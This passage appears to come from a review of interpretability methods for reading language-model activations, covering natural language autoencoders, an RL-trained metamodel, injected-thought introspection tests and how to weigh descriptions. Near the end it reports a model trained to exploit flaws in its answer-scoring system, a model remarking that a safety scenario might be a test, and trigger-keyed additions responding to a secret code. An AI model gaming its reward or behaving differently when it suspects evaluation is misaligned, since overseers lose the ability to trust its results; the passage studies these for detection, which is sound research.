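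Because the edited text contained "mouse", the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit doesn't mention saying odd or even numbers, so it must have changed something that affects the choice between them. But the set-up is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

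A description can contain false statements even when the activation is successfully reconstructed from it. The verbaliser's descriptions contain false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a specific chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Such an error does little harm to reconstruction, because the name of a Korean chronicle still leads the reconstructor to activations for Korean history.

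When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These tests cover only claims about the source text, which a researcher can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way.

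### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their metamodel, a language model trained to interpret another model's internals, receives a direction v and writes an example text that should activate it. The original model then reads the text without any edit, and the researchers compute

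score = the highest cosine similarity between v and the activation of any token in the text

If a text has three tokens with similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, it scores 0.7, the highest of the three. Reinforcement learning rewards the metamodel for high scores. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it once, without a trained reconstructor or another model to grade it.

A metamodel trained for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B was given activations from passages it had not seen. Its first attempt reached a similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60. These similarities were calculated after subtracting the average activation, because a large part that all activations share would otherwise inflate them.

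Steering vectors were a harder test, because the metamodel had seen none in training. The researchers built difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts, using 48 texts with each concept and 48 without it. They also took 119 vectors optimised to produce behaviours or opinions. For each vector, GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts and chose the matching concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

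| Texts shown to the judge | Difference of means | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Metamodel's examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of the J-lens's top tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best matches from web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Replies of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New texts written to show the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

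The differences between the metamodel and the autoencoder are too small to be reliable. Both identified difference-of-means vectors more often than optimised ones, which makes sense because an optimised vector only has to produce the right output. The steered model's own replies show the opposite pattern, because they reflect the effect of adding a vector, whereas the metamodel's examples reflect the kind of text whose activations point in its direction.

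Choosing from ten candidates is also much easier than naming a concept without help. A vector for formality that also carried a preference for short replies would still pass if "formal" was the closest option. The test shows that the main concept is recognisable, but it wouldn't detect the unintended differences that make steering vectors unreliable.

The forward pass shows only that a text activates the direction, and the score depends on a single token. A reader may still draw the wrong conclusion about which part of the text matters, and the examples may miss other things that activate the direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured this gap in coverage with sparse autoencoder features. A model described each feature from the metamodel's examples, and a judge used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The judge identified 38% of the passages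 that did, compared with 71% when the description came from web passages. The metamodel's examples tend to resemble one another because training rewards the single best text and doesn't reward variety.

The metamodel also failed to activate about 11% of features in eight attempts and 6.5% in 64 attempts. It failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of features related to topics. Perhaps a direction alone often doesn't specify the layout in which a feature appears.

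Both methods can name things that the source text only implies. One passage never mentions war but describes a woman who keeps a ration book in a drawer after a telegram. The metamodel wrote a similar passage containing the word "war". On 102 passages of this kind, the metamodel named the unstated concept in 28.4% of them and the autoencoder in 48.0%. On 92 factual prompts that require an intermediate step, such as working out that a mammal rhyming with "chair" is a bear, the figures were 50.0% for the metamodel and 81.5% for the autoencoder.

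These results may not show what Qwen had inferred, because the problem that Li and colleagues identified applies here too. A metamodel that recovered the telegram and the ration book could infer the war by itself. Removing "war" from the metamodel's example and running Qwen on the text again would help test this. If the score fell more than it does when other words are removed, the original activation probably contained the concept of war.

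### Asking the model about its own activations

A researcher can also skip the second prompt, add a concept's vector to a model's activations during a conversation, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that Claude models could sometimes detect such a vector and name its concept, but called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms, with the best results in models trained to act as assistants. The prompt's wording can greatly affect detection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected 0.3% of injections at first and 39.9% after the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, while false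 alarms rose by only 0.6%.

A model may say it detects an injected thought only because the added vector disturbs it enough to make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because researchers measure it in runs without an added vector. Correctly naming the concept isn't decisive evidence of introspection either, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore compares the model's answers about injected thoughts with its answers to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection. *Latent Introspection* found smaller shifts on control questions, which counts against a general tendency to say yes in the model it tested.

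Another explanation is that the model detects an anomaly but can't identify its source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an edit to their internal state from a change to the input text, which suggests a general sensitivity to anomalies. This would also fit Hahami and colleagues' finding that Llama could often identify which of ten sentences they had edited, because the edited sentence attracted more attention in the next layer.

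*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of these experiments, repeats them on a wide range of models, and tests several explanations that don't involve introspection. It also examines how much models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers, since that habit could hide a real ability. The review calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. It leaves open whether the strongest models are different, because only the companies that own them can run the necessary tests. For now, a model's report of an injected concept is weaker evidence about its activations than a description that someone can check against the original model.

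### Correct, wrong and missing descriptions

How much a correct description reveals depends on how likely the same words would have been without the information. By Bayes' rule, the description multiplies the odds that the content is there by

P(description if the content is there) / P(description if it is not)

Suppose a describing model answers "green" for 95% of activations from contexts with green broccoli and 60% of those from contexts with purple broccoli, and otherwise answers "purple". The answer "green" then multiplies the odds that the broccoli was green by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while the answer "purple" multiplies the odds that it was purple by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A correct description of something unexpected is therefore much stronger evidence than a correct but predictable one, which is weak evidence.

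Even strong evidence of this kind shows only that the activation contains the information, or enough for the describing model to infer it, and not that the original model uses or believes it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies Patchscopes at scale, makes a similar distinction. Decoding an activation to "Paris" measures how prominent the concept is, not whether the model takes Paris to be the true answer. Steering with an edited description, as in the reward experiment, is one way to test whether the information affects the output.

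A wrong description doesn't show that the activation contains wrong information, or that it lacks the right information. "Green" can appear in the description while the activation still raises the probability of "purple". A false detail may also be close to the truth, as with the Korean chronicle. Readers can catch a false claim about the source text by checking the text, but they may not notice a false claim about the model's intentions, so claims about intentions are better treated as hypotheses. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

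The more often a method detects concepts that are present, the more strongly an omission from its description suggests that a concept is absent. Suppose a method never names an absent concept, and the concept in question has even odds of being present. If the method detects 28% of the concepts that are present, roughly the metamodel's rate on implied concepts, an omission lowers the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 42%. At the autoencoder's rate of 81.5% on the factual prompts, an omission lowers it to 16%.

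The metamodel sometimes fails to report information that its input contains. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to Qwen that respond to a secret three-digit code. The additions responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and to 0.1% of those with other codes, so the directions they used to read activations must have distinguished the codes. When given these directions, the metamodel never named the code. When the triggers were ordinary words, such as "violin", it named them in 69% of samples, though this figure counts only whichever sign of each direction gave the better result.

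What can be read from an activation also depends on its token and layer. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, yet the autoencoder's descriptions of tokens right next to that statement didn't mention it. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model identified those flaws as the reason for its odd habits. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through included some of the habits but not the reason.
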